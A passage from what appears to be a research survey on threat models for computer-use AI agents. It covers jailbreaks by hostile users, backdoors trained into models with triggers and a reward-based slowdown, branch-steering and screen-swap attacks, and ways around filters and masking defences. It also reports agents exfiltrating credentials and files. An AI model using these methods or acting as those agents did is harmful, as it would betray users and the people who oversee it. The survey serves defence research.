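Human approval is vulnerable to the same race. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, describe a page that shows a harmless payee while the user approves a payment, then replaces it as the browser submits the form. Their browser records the approved payee and amount, compares them with the outgoing request, and cancels the payment if they differ. Because it checks only these details, a moving advertisement doesn't cause a false alarm. They leave systematic tests with changing pages to future work.

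### What does the attacker gain?

A confused deputy is a program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its authority. The term goes back to a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. Action Rebinding is a clear example, because the attacker's app has no permission to send text messages, but the agent can operate an app that has it. The other two attackers start from different positions.

| Attacker's starting point | What the attacker can already do | What the agent adds |
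|---|---|---|
| Android app without dangerous permissions | Show its own screens and open other apps | Taps inside those apps, such as sending a text message |
| Owner of a web page | Change anything on that page | Clicks or purchases the agent might have rejected on the updated page |
| Program in the user's desktop session | Run any code with the user's ordinary privileges | Possibly little beyond concealment |

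An attacker who runs a program on the user's desktop has the least need for the agent. With the user's privileges, that program can read the user's files. It could presumably also click using the ordinary automation library that produced the agent's clicks in the study. An attacker who can rewrite the checkout page could probably submit the form directly.

An attacker would still have reasons to use the agent. The order would appear to come from a trusted assistant doing what its user asked, and the attacker's program would never have to send a suspicious click itself. The agent would help the attacker more on a system that lets programs open windows but prevents them from controlling one another. However, the study does not compare its attacks with what the same program could do alone, so a 100 percent success rate is a poor guide to how much extra harm the agent makes possible.

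In *Visual Confused Deputy*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) extend Hardy's term to any click that lands on a different element from the one the model intended. They list three causes: ordinary grounding errors, altered screenshots, and changes between the screenshot and the click. This definition is useful for designing a check, since all three causes lead to a click on the wrong element, but it also covers mistakes in which nobody has tricked the agent. Their defence examines the image at the click position and the model's stated reasoning, but they do not claim that it covers changes in that interval between screenshot and click.

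The outsider in the invoice example has the weakest position. This attacker could shift the bookkeeper's inbox by one row by sending an email at the right moment, but could not see when the agent takes its screenshot or which message it is about to open. It would be easier to send a false invoice and wait for the agent to read it.

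## What if the user, the task or the training cannot be trusted?

The invoice threat model assumes that the bookkeeper is honest, that paying the invoice harms nobody and that nobody has tampered with the agent's model. Most published threat models make the same three assumptions, and any one of them can be false even if the other two are true.

### A hostile user

Suppose the bookkeeper leaves the computer unlocked, and a visitor asks the agent to pay 480 euros into the visitor's account. The screen is genuine and contains no planted text. Comparing the agent's actions with its instruction would not expose the attack, because the instruction itself is malicious. The agent would have to recognise that the request would harm the firm.

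*Alignment Is Local* (An, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested phone agents against this kind of attacker, who might be using the agent on a shared device or a victim's phone. The attacker controls only what they say to the agent and can't change the screen, the model or the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. The screenshot stays fixed throughout each case.

The study has 43 harmful cases, such as reading out someone else's identity number or switching off a security setting. For each case, the researchers varied the attack in two ways:

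- **Wording.** An explicit request states the harmful aim. A concealed one presents it as a routine or urgent chore.
- **Length.** The attacker either makes a single request in a new conversation or works towards the same aim over four turns.

This produced 172 single requests and 86 four-turn conversations, half of them explicit and half concealed. Each model received all of them twice, once with a plain system prompt and once with a short added instruction to refuse risky operations. An attack counted as successful if the agent's reply materially advanced the harmful aim. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged each case first, and two researchers reviewed every verdict.

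| Test condition | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single request, plain prompt | 33.7% | 40.1% | 76.7% |
| Single request, safety instruction | 23.8% | 14.5% | 37.2% |
| Four turns, plain prompt | 53.5% | 62.8% | 79.1% |
| Four turns, safety instruction | 44.2% | 34.9% | 58.1% |

The safety instruction lowered the success of single requests by 10 to 40 percentage points. It rarely made the agents refuse harmless requests, although the study tested only 23 harmless scenarios.

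With the safety instruction in place, four-turn conversations succeeded about 20 percentage points more often than single requests. An and colleagues conclude that single-request tests overstate how safe an agent is in use. They are probably right, but a four-turn conversation also gives the attacker four chances instead of one. If GPT-5.6 Sol had a 14.5 percent chance of failing at each of four independent turns, it would fail in 47 percent of conversations, more than the measured 34.9 percent. This comparison is rough because the early turns are milder than the single requests. Still, the extra chances could account for the whole increase, even if the earlier turns did not make the model easier to persuade.

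The evidence on wording is weaker. Under the safety instruction, concealed requests did better than explicit ones on all three models, by 9.3 points on Qwen3.7-Plus and by 3.5 points, or only three requests out of 86, on the other two.

These rates measure what the agents replied, so an agent that agreed to confirm a transfer might still have failed to confirm it. The requests were also written in advance, and a person who adapted their requests to the agent's answers might succeed more often.

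A hostile user may get more help from an agent than from the same model in a chat window. *A Survey on Agentic Security* describes an experiment that started with GPT-4o as a chatbot and added the parts of a web agent one at a time. The chatbot clearly refused every malicious request. The refusal rate fell to 93.3 percent when the user's goal moved into the system prompt, to 73.3 percent when the model chose its actions over several steps, and to 53.3 percent when it also received a running record of events. GPT-4o is an old model, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents.

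### A harmless instruction

Harm can also result when an honest user gives an agent a harmless instruction. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* tests this with OS-BLIND, a benchmark of 300 handwritten desktop tasks in 12 categories, which form two clusters. In the first, the danger is already in the environment, such as a phishing page the user has unknowingly asked the agent to open. In the second, the task looks normal and the harm comes from how the agent carries it out.

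The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent caused harm in at least one of three runs. Opening a phishing page doesn't count as harm unless the agent also submits personal information.

| Category | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Danger in the environment** | **159** | **82.4%** | **54.7%** |
| Credential phishing | 64 | 75.0% | 57.8% |
| Risky financial sites | 20 | 75.0% | 80.0% |
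| Illegal content | 25 | 84.0% | 48.0% |
| Pop-up attacks | 50 | 94.0% | 44.0% |
| **Harm from the agent's actions** | **141** | **62.4%** | **40.4%** |
| Data exfiltration | 25 | 92.0% | 44.0% |
| Malware deployment | 32 | 50.0% | 28.1% |
| System sabotage | 14 | 42.9% | 21.4% |
| Code injection | 13 | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Fraud and forgery | 19 | 42.1% | 31.6% |
| Deceptive agreements | 13 | 76.9% | 61.5% |
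| Misinformation | 13 | 46.2% | 23.1% |
| Harassment | 12 | 75.0% | 66.7% |

Across all 300 tasks, the rate was 73.0 percent for Sonnet and 48.0 percent for Opus. Six open models caused harm in at least 90 percent of the tasks in each cluster and never explicitly refused. Rewriting the instructions to be openly malicious lowered success rates substantially, so the original harmless wording was partly responsible for the high rates.

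The Claude models usually refused at the first step or not at all. This is a weakness when the danger appears later, for example in a file the agent opens halfway through the task.

Dividing the work between two models, with GPT-5 planning the task and Sonnet operating the screen, raised the rate from 73.0 to 92.7 percent. The planner breaks a request such as "log in to the bank and transfer funds" into small steps like typing a username, which look harmless on their own. The researchers tested this explanation on 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused when working alone but the pair had not. Sonnet caused harm in 27.9 percent of them when given the original instruction again and in 79.1 percent when given the planner's list of steps instead. The choice of tasks probably exaggerates the gap, but because both conditions used the same model and tasks, it is still good evidence that the breakdown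 into steps matters.

Some of these failures need no attacker. In one type of task, the agent forwards a document containing confidential credentials to someone outside the organisation, and the "attack success rate" is the rate of such accidents. The bookkeeper could cause the same harm by asking the agent to send an accountant a folder of invoices that also contains a list of passwords.

Other tasks have an attacker, because someone had to build the phishing page or write the scam email. The two clusters don't cleanly separate tasks with an attacker from tasks without one. The second cluster includes malicious scripts sent by email and software projects with harmful setup files. In the software projects, both Claude models trusted the written instructions and ran the setup scripts without reading them.

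A harmless instruction doesn't prove that the user is honest. In the harassment tasks, Opus read an abusive message and forwarded it as asked. A user who wanted to harass someone could word the request the same way. Some of the harms are also open to dispute. Opus recognised one site as a betting platform and still wrote the requested strategy guide for it, but many users would consider that ordinary help.

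### A tampered model

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* assumes that nobody has tampered with the model, even though the model makes bad decisions. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* drops this assumption and allows for an attacker who influences the training data or the rewards. It divides an agent's life into four stages:

- **Creation:** developers choose the training data, the rewards and the kinds of action the agent can take.
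- **Deployment:** someone connects the agent to real accounts, tools and permissions.
- **Operation:** the agent carries out tasks on live screens.
- **Maintenance:** the model, its tools and the software around it change after release.

The framework separates the stage at which a failure becomes visible from the stage at which its cause entered. For example, a payment to the wrong account becomes visible during operation, but the cause might be a false invoice that arrived that morning, an overly broad banking permission granted at deployment, or tampering during creation. The framework places each problem at the earliest stage where someone introduced it or could still have limited it. This helps with diagnosis, though real incidents often have causes at several stages.

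Tampering with a model during training can leave a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular input (the trigger). *Hidden Ghost Hand* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker is a malicious AI provider or hosting platform that controls the training data and process. Training such models is expensive, so many users download one or pay for access instead.

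The backdoor activates only when the user's request contains a chosen phrase, such as "change the setting", and the task has reached a certain point, defined by an earlier action, the state of the screen or the progress made. The model then inserts one extra action, which runs a malicious tool in the background, and returns to the user's task. The user still sees the requested result, such as an alarm set or a setting changed.

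The researchers trained the backdoor into OS-Atlas-Base-7B and tested it on recorded phone tasks. When both conditions were met, the model produced the attacker's exact action at least 99.7 percent of the time. Its ordinary performance barely changed on one dataset, where exactly correct actions fell from 72.5 to 72.3 percent. On the harder instructions in another dataset, correct action types fell from 86.0 to 82.9 percent, a larger loss than the 1 percent given in the study's abstract. An older method with a fixed sentence as the trigger worked as reliably but cut exactly correct actions from 75.8 to 61.1 percent on one test, a loss that users would be more likely to notice.

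The attacker needs considerable control over training. The attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time only when more than 5 percent of the training data was poisoned, and much less often at 1 percent. Someone who can slip a few examples into a public dataset is therefore much less able to plant a working backdoor than the provider is. But the backdoor is hard to remove, and it still worked 80.6 percent of the time after further training on clean data.

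In that study, the user unknowingly sets off the backdoor, whereas in *AgentRAE* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) the attacker chooses when to set it off. The attacker first distributes a tampered model and later sends the victim an ordinary message. The message produces a notification on the victim's phone, and the app icon in that notification triggers the backdoor. Different apps' icons trigger different actions, such as clicking, typing text or reporting too early that the task is complete. The attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time across ten actions.

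This attacker acts during both creation and operation. They also need the victim's contact details, which the researchers expect them to find in leaked data, and their notification must be visible when the agent takes its screenshot. If the icon alone is the trigger, a genuine message from the same app should also set off the backdoor, so the tampering could soon be noticed on a phone that receives many such messages.

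A backdoor can also work through rewards, the scores that reinforcement learning uses to encourage some outputs over others. Li, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *SlowBA*, used rewards to make an agent slow while keeping most of its actions correct. The trigger is a common pop-up, such as a website's request to show notifications. They first trained the model on long-winded answers, then gave each new answer y a reward based on its length:

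- With the trigger: r(y) = 2 × length / 8,192
- Without the trigger, under 1,024 tokens: r(y) = 0
- Without the trigger, 1,024 tokens or more: r(y) = −length / 8,192

An answer of 4,096 tokens earns a reward of 1 if the pop-up is present and a penalty of 0.5 if it is absent. The model therefore learns to write at length only when it sees the pop-up. Longer answers take more time, so the agent may miss a task's time limit even if it chose the right click. The delay also widens the observation-to-action gap, which could help an attacker who changes the screen before the click.

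### What each threat model trusts

The table compares these threat models with those from earlier sections. "Yes" means the threat model treats that part as trustworthy. A task is trustworthy if carrying out the instruction as given should cause no harm. Weights are trustworthy if nobody has tampered with them, even if the model makes mistakes.

| Threat model | User | Task | Screen | Pipeline | Weights |
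|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who plants text, pop-ups or images | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| App or relay that alters data inside the pipeline | Yes | Yes | Varies | No | Yes |
| Attacker who changes the screen before the click | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hostile user (An and colleagues) | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless instruction (*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*) | Yes | No | Varies | Yes | Yes |
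| Backdoor that the user sets off (Cheng and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Backdoor set off by the attacker's notification (Luo and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Success rates from different rows are not comparable because they measure different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes the general argument using jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests. The paper treats a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. The threat model defines that probability by specifying what counts as success and the attacker's goals and resources. If two studies define it differently, a larger sample won't make their rates comparable.

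Three of the rates in this section measure different things, so the highest does not necessarily mark the greatest danger. In *Hidden Ghost Hand*, a tampered model chose the attacker's action at 99.7 percent of triggered steps. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 73.0 percent of tasks ended in harm at least once in three runs. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a helpful reply to 23.8 percent of single hostile requests. The backdoor rate is the highest of the three, but it does not account for how often anyone installs a tampered model.

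The number of tries can affect an attack's measured success rate more than any other factor. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison in which one jailbreak method had a single try per prompt and the other had 392. An attack that works 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. Identical success rates can also measure different things. *A Survey on Agentic Security* found two studies that both report an average success rate of 84.30 percent, but they count different kinds of event, and one averages across 13 models while the other averages across three application areas.

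Rates within a row can also mislead if the judge makes different errors on different models. Suppose attacks succeed half the time on each of two models. If the judge correctly identifies 90 percent of the real successes on the first model but also counts 30 percent of the failures as successes, the reported rate is 60 percent. If those figures are 76 and 16 percent on the second, the reported rate is 46 percent. The second model looks safer, even though the judge is right 80 percent of the time on both. An and colleagues' comparison of the same requests with and without a safety instruction is less prone to this problem, because the model stays the same and people reviewed every verdict.

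## How does a defence depend on the attacker it assumes?

Training and detectors make a computer-use agent less likely to obey a planted instruction, but neither can rule it out. Some researchers instead design the agent so that certain attacks fail even if the model that reads the attacker's text obeys it completely. This guarantee assumes a stated limit on what the attacker can do, and it no longer holds if the real attacker can do more.

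*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for agents that follow a fixed plan and call tools through text. In one example, an agent looks up its user's account number, reads an email and summarises it. The email contains an instruction to open a web address that includes the account number, which would send the number to the attacker. If the agent's program switches off web access as soon as the agent reads anything untrusted, no email can cause this leak. The proof assumes that each planted instruction triggers a single tool call, and that secrets don't affect whether the model follows an instruction. If an instruction can instead overwrite a stored value that the plan later sends, this protection can fail.

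The theorem also covers only leaks. An attacker can divert the bookkeeper's payment without learning anything secret, so the theorem doesn't apply to the invoice example. Switching off payments in the same way would also block the genuine payment.

### A plan written before the agent sees the screen

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL, an earlier defence for agents that call tools through text. The design divides the agent between two models. A planner receives the user's instruction and writes a complete program before the agent has looked at anything. A reader, which is a vision-language model, then looks at the screen and answers the program's questions. An ordinary interpreter runs the steps and carries the answers from one step to the next without ever showing them to the planner.

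For the invoice, the plan might be:

1. Ask the reader whether the inbox is open. If it isn't, open it.
2. Ask where this morning's message from Alder Print is, and click there.
3. Ask for the amount and the account number, and store both.
4. Open the bank's page, type the stored values into the form and click Confirm.

Suppose an attacker's email tells the agent to forward the firm's address book. The email may deceive the reader, but the plan has no step that forwards anything, and the reader cannot add one. Foerster and colleagues call this control-flow integrity, meaning the agent carries out only actions the planner wrote. It holds no matter how persuasive the text is, as long as the attacker can't reach the planner, the interpreter or the user's instruction.

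The planner can't see the screen, so its plan must allow for pop-ups, failed clicks and unexpected pages. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the average plan had 41 function calls and 40 branches, and roughly half of its steps were fallbacks that never ran. Some tasks are impossible under this design. If the user asks the agent to follow the steps in an email, the planner can't write those steps without reading the email.

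The paper's summary of the cost in completed tasks is generous. It reports that the design improves small open models by up to 19 percent and retains up to 57 percent of the performance of large closed ones. Both figures give the protected agent several attempts and the unprotected agent one:

| Model reading the screen | Unprotected, one attempt | Protected, one attempt | Protected, several attempts |
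|---|---:|---:|---:|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, all 369 tasks | 24.4% | 22.0% | 29.0% (three) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 109 tasks it solved unprotected | 100% | 28.4% | 56.9% (five) |

The first row counts 30 tasks that have no automatic check as successes throughout. The second row somewhat overstates the loss, because an unprotected agent would probably also fail some of those 109 tasks on a second run. Still, a user who wants a task done once should expect the stronger model to lose far more than the headline figure.

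### Steering the plan down an existing branch

The interpreter chooses between branches of the plan based on the reader's answers, and the attacker controls part of what the reader sees. For example, many plans for web tasks include a step such as "if a cookie notice is visible, click its accept button". An attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. The reader reports a notice and gives its position, the interpreter clicks the advertisement, and the browser opens the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, and it uses only actions that were already in the plan.

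They argue that an attacker could realistically know the task and the available functions and roughly predict the plan, because a website supports a limited number of tasks and planners tend to solve them in similar ways. Their own measurements only partly support the claim that planners work similarly, since plans for the same task used functions in similar proportions but shared few complete paths. The cookie attack doesn't require such an accurate prediction, though, because the developers' standing instructions tell the planner how to handle cookie notices. An advertiser who knows only those instructions could try the attack on any visitor.

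The researchers tested two checks on the reader. One compares its answer with the structure of the page, and the other has a second model examine the screenshot as well. The first flagged 6 of 10 fake cookie notices in ordinary image advertisements. The second flagged 5 of 10 in advertisements whose own page code can conceal that they are advertisements. With up to five attempts per task, the first check also raised false alarms on 4 of 17 harmless tasks, and the second on 3.

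Neither check caught an advertisement with altered pixels. On a medical site, the ad made the reader click a particular drug instead of a database of natural products and give a plausible reason for the choice. The attacker needed the reader's weights, and the paper demonstrates the attack on only one page.

In October, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) reported a larger test in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*. They ran 74 attacks against both this design and an ordinary agent that decides step by step. The attacks succeeded 87.8 percent of the time against the fixed-plan design and 90.5 percent against the ordinary agent, so the fixed plan gave almost no protection against attacks written to exploit what it already allowed.

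In the invoice example, the design would stop the email about the address book but not the false invoice. If the reader picks the attacker's message in step 2, or reads the wrong account number in step 3, the interpreter types that number into the genuine bank form. One false value is enough here, because the bookkeeper has asked for a payment, the account number comes from an email, and the rest of the plan sends the money to that account. Foerster and colleagues, in contrast, consider fund transfers a difficult target because the attacker would have to corrupt at least two of the reader's answers, such as the positions of the recipient field and the confirm button.

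Zingrillo and colleagues propose COBRA, which attaches limits to each branch before the agent starts. A separate program checks every outgoing web request against the current branch's limits. COBRA stopped all 199 attacks in their full test and kept 97 percent of the agent's performance on harmless tasks. When they switched off the protection each attack was meant to test, 174 of the 199 succeeded.

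This helps the bookkeeper more if COBRA has a user-approved description of the operations on the bank's site. COBRA can then limit the transfer request to a specific account number. If neither the instruction nor an authorised source supplies that number, it prompts the bookkeeper for it before starting. Without the description, COBRA checks only which site the request goes to, so it would allow a transfer to any account through the right bank. The limits also have to reflect what the user wanted, and COBRA does not check actions that send no web request, such as deleting a local file.

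### Hiding what outsiders wrote

SA-CUA, the design by Seip and colleagues, shows the planner the screen but blacks out everything an outsider could have influenced. The user first lists the websites and email contacts they trust. On a trusted site, the program hides the page's content by default and reveals only the parts that a rule marks as the operator's own, such as menus and fixed labels. A model proposes these rules from the accessibility tree with the text removed, so an attacker's text can't cause it to mark a region as trusted. A final check reads the text, but it can only delete rules.

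*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier design that does the reverse, hiding the parts of a page labelled "untrusted" and showing the rest. It assumes an honest site owner, who also supplies the labels in the main tests. A missing label exposes the planner to the attacker, whereas a missing rule in SA-CUA only hides something useful.

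When Seip and colleagues had models do the labelling for both designs, the earlier design left 37 to 44 percent of untrusted free text visible on web pages, and SA-CUA left none. Nikolić and colleagues had measured misses of at most 8.5 percent on three sites, but they counted groups of similar elements and used a narrower definition of untrusted content. The two results are compatible, and much of the gap may come from the difference in definitions. SA-CUA also hid 56 to 77 percent of the trusted elements on those web pages, compared with about 5 percent for the earlier design.

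The planner often needs a value from the hidden part of the screen. A second model reads it and returns it in a fixed format, such as an email address. The planner can report this value to the user without seeing it, but before using it in a click or a form, it must have the value endorsed, which means checked against a trusted source in a way the value can't influence. In one test, a forum thread gave the address of a text-editor plugin with one letter changed in the author's name. The address matched neither the model's knowledge nor GitHub's records, and the agent installed the genuine plugin.

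Seip and colleagues tested SA-CUA, the CaMeL design and an unprotected agent on the same tasks. The table shows the results with GPT-5.6-Luna as the planner and one run per task. No attack succeeded against either protected agent.

| Test | Tasks | Attacks that succeeded on the unprotected agent | Completed, unprotected | Completed, CaMeL design | Completed, SA-CUA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
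| Planted instruction unrelated to the task | 42 | 7.1% | 97.6% | 73.8% | 100.0% |
| Planted instruction posing as a step in the task | 65 | 38.5% | 98.5% | 27.7% | 81.5% |
| False value in place of the correct one | 78 | 38.5% | 60.3% | 29.5% | 69.2% |
| OSWorld, no attack | 36 | – | 58.3% | 8.3% | 38.9% |
| Simulated websites, no attack | 99 | – | 91.9% | 19.2% | 49.5% |

The CaMeL design let through no attacks in the tests by Seip and colleagues, but 87.8 percent in those by Zingrillo and colleagues. Both results can be right, because Zingrillo and colleagues wrote attacks to exploit choices that the plan left open. In the tests by Seip and colleagues, the design also failed so many tasks that it often can't have got far enough to do harm. For example, it completed none of the 28 email tasks.

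SA-CUA's own result of zero successful attacks also needs careful reading, because the attacker in these tests writes the payload in advance, without seeing the user's request, and never revises it. An adaptive attacker who studied the masking rules would be a harder test. Masking also seems to have provided most of the protection. When the researchers removed the endorsement step and the ban on clicking in hidden regions in a run with another model, Qwen3.8-27B, only 1 of 65 attacks posing as a step and 3 of 78 false values succeeded.

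### The invoice and the trusted list

Six of the email tasks closely resemble the invoice example. The user asks the agent to collect invoices from certain suppliers and forward them to a colleague in accounts. The attacker sends a fake invoice, sometimes from acme-suppliers.com when the real supplier uses acme-supplies.com. A trusted file on the computer lists the open invoices and the exact addresses they come from. SA-CUA never used a fake invoice, but it completed only 36 percent of all the email tasks with GPT-5.6-Luna and 8 percent with Qwen3.8-27B. Lookalike senders fooled Claude Sonnet 5 in two of ten difficult cases, and it sent a confidential sales report to an impostor.

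These tasks end with the agent forwarding an invoice, which is easier than paying one. In another test, the user asked the agent to send 100 dollars to a shop using the shop's correct account number, which appeared only on an untrusted part of the page. The unprotected agent completed the task, but SA-CUA could not, because it had nothing to check the number against.

The bookkeeper's agent would have the same problem. If Alder Print's address is in the contact list, SA-CUA can tell the genuine email from one with a lookalike address. But it still can't type the account number into the bank's form unless a trusted record, such as the firm's own list of supplier accounts, contains the same number. Such a record lets the genuine payment through and blocks the false one, but without it both fail. The payment's safety therefore depends on somebody keeping that record accurate.

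The payment amount may be less well protected than the account number. SA-CUA reveals isolated prices, dates and similar short values to the planner even when an outsider wrote them, because they are too limited to express an instruction. The planner would treat a wrong price as trusted, and this can still cause a wrong payment.

Seip and colleagues exclude attacks that compromise a trusted source. What would happen then depends on which source the attacker takes over:

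- **Alder Print's mailbox.** The false invoice comes from the correct address, so the sender check passes. If the task is only to forward the invoice, the agent could forward the fake. A payment would still fail if the account number has to match the firm's own list.
- **The record used for checking.** If the agent looks up account numbers on Alder Print's website and the attacker has changed the number there, the false number matches and the agent pays.
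- **The interface of a trusted site.** The planner sees this text unmasked, so the attacker can address the planner directly. This is the access that the whole design is meant to prevent.

Even the tests did not strictly keep to the boundary, because the researchers used GitHub, where anyone can publish, as a reference for checking software. Some tasks would otherwise have been impossible. SA-CUA also does not guarantee confidentiality, so the agent could still disclose private information in a public post. Neither threat model covers an attacker who swaps the screen just before a click, and stopping that attack would require a separate check before clicking.

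### Limiting the damage

Containment restricts what the agent can reach in case an attack succeeds. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how the company does this. In Claude Cowork, its desktop product for general office work, the model's code runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can open only the folders the user has shared with it. Passwords stay outside the virtual machine, and a network filter allows traffic only to approved domains. These limits apply whether the model has obeyed an attacker, misunderstood the task or followed a careless user.

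The company began to rely less on permission requests after finding that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved about 93 percent of them. Users gave each request less attention as the number of requests grew. Building limits into Claude Code's environment cut the number of requests by 84 percent.

Containment helps most when the user unknowingly gives the agent the attacker's instruction, as an internal exercise in February 2026 showed. A researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt for Claude Code that looked like routine work. One of its steps was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee pasted in the prompt, and Claude carried out that step in 24 of 25 runs. Neither the CaMeL design nor SA-CUA is meant to stop this attack, because both treat the user's instructions as trusted. A filter that blocks the outside address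 works no matter who wrote the instruction.

The filter also relies on attackers being unable to use the approved domains. An outside report to Anthropic showed that this was false for Cowork. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account through Anthropic's service. The filter allowed the upload because the destination was approved. Anthropic has since added a check that such requests carry the session's own credentials, and now treats approving a domain as permitting everything the domain offers. Customers can judge such assumptions only if they know about them. Willison (2026), a programmer who often writes about AI security, praised the write-up because companies rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly.

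Containment would protect the bookkeeper's other files, because an agent that followed instructions in a malicious email couldn't open documents outside the shared folder or upload them to an unapproved site. But the agent needs the bank's site to do its job, and the filter would allow a transfer to the attacker, just as it allowed the upload, because both go through approved sites.

To limit this loss, the firm would need a restriction at the bank. It could give the agent a separate login that pays only registered suppliers, which would block payments to the false account unless the attacker got onto the register. A daily limit of 500 euros would not stop the first false payment of 480 euros, but it would stop a second one on the same day, even if the attacker had taken over the agent completely.

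## Which attackers do developers test against, and which have been seen in practice?

A restricted bank login limits the loss once the model has failed. Before each release, developers measure how often the model fails and publish the results in a system card, a document describing a new model's abilities and safety tests. The results depend heavily on which attacker they test against.

### A deliberately permissive attacker

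Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, uses a "deliberately permissive" threat model. The attacker can tune attacks on the same scenarios used for scoring and gets many attempts at each. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually have neither advantage, because they don't know how the target has set up its agent and each further attempt makes detection more likely.

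The risk of detection is a weaker constraint on real attackers than it seems, because an attacker who subscribes to the same agent can rehearse on their own machine, where the victim never sees the failures. Xiong and colleagues showed this with their forum comments. The victim's inbox, files and exact request are harder to copy, so the tests are permissive mainly because the attacker knows the scenario in advance.

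The attacker also differs from test to test. Shade, which appears twice in the table, is an automated attack tool from the security company Gray Swan. It combines search, reinforcement learning and human insights to improve its attacks. The Opus 5 card and Anthropic's later card for Claude Fable 5.1 describe the tool.

| Test | Source of the attacks | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario |
|---|---|---:|---:|
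| Gray Swan benchmark | People in public competitions, attacking various models | 28, later 37 | Scored at 1, 10 and 15 |
| Coding | Shade, trained on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models | 40 | 200 |
| Computer use | Shade, tuned on the test scenarios | 14 | 200 |
| Browser use | Professional testers, in the later version attacking Claude Opus 4.7 | 129, later 110 | 10 |

In all four tests, the attacker is an outsider who plants instructions in content the agent reads. The attacker cannot alter the screenshot file, swap the window before a click or tamper with the model's weights.

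### The public competition

Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people use planted instructions to try to make leading models do irreversible harm, such as stealing private data, destroying data, compromising a system or making an unintended payment. Gray Swan worked with several model developers and two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to build a benchmark from the entries. It removed duplicates and kept the attacks that transferred best between models.

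The version in the Opus 5 card has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, which cover coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 percent of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time.

The table compares Opus 5 with other models. The last column uses larger sets of attacks drawn from two rounds of competitions. Anthropic's set has 1,804 attacks. The two GPT models' figures in that column come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which uses a set of 1,810.

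| Model | July set, 1 attempt | July set, 15 attempts | Larger set, 15 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark | – | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 43.9% | – |

Opus 5's rate more than doubled on the larger set, although the model was no weaker than before. Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and several hundred attacks. It had also begun testing Claude models with Anthropic's misuse classifiers switched on, and these sometimes redirect requests to an older model. A score from this benchmark therefore needs to be reported with the benchmark version.

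The companies' models weren't tested under quite the same conditions. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards specific to prompt injection, while the other models ran on their public services, which may include such safeguards. Any resulting bias probably made the Claude models look worse, so their lead on these attacks seems real. Models that competitors attacked directly also tend to score worse, because people tailor their attacks to the model they are attacking. Anthropic warned in July that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result was not comparable for this reason, and left such models out of the later card.

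Fable 5.1's overall attack success rate of 1.0 percent is an average over three kinds of work, so it can be misleading for a computer-use agent. After 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 0.3 percent of the time in coding and never in tool use, but 4.1 percent of the time on graphical interfaces. The graphical-interface figure is the relevant one for choosing a model to operate a desktop.

### Fifteen attempts, or two hundred

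If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For GPT-5.6 Sol on the July set, a single attempt succeeds 3.1 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed 38 percent of the time, but the measured rate was 20.0 percent.

The gap probably exists because scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose attacks succeed 15.5 percent of the time in one scenario out of five and never in the other four. The average for a single attempt is still 3.1 percent. With 15 attempts, an attacker breaks the weak scenario 92 percent of the time and the others never, so the average is about 18 percent. More attempts don't help in scenarios that never break, and the number of such scenarios can't be determined from the single-attempt average.

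The computer-use test in the Anthropic card from July shows the same effect on a larger scale. Against Claude Opus 4.8 with thinking switched on (the model reasons in text before it acts), 7.14 percent of 2,800 attempts succeeded. The test made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios and broke 7 of them. If all scenarios were equally difficult, ten attempts at each would have broken about half of them, and 200 practically all.

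Opus 5's results were even more uneven. The attacker succeeded in 0.54 percent of attempts, or about 15 in total, all in one scenario. If the attacker had been equally likely to succeed in every scenario, about nine of them would have had successes. The success rate in the scenario where it succeeded was roughly 7.5 percent, 14 times the published average. Each of the others had no successes in 200 attempts, though its true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent.

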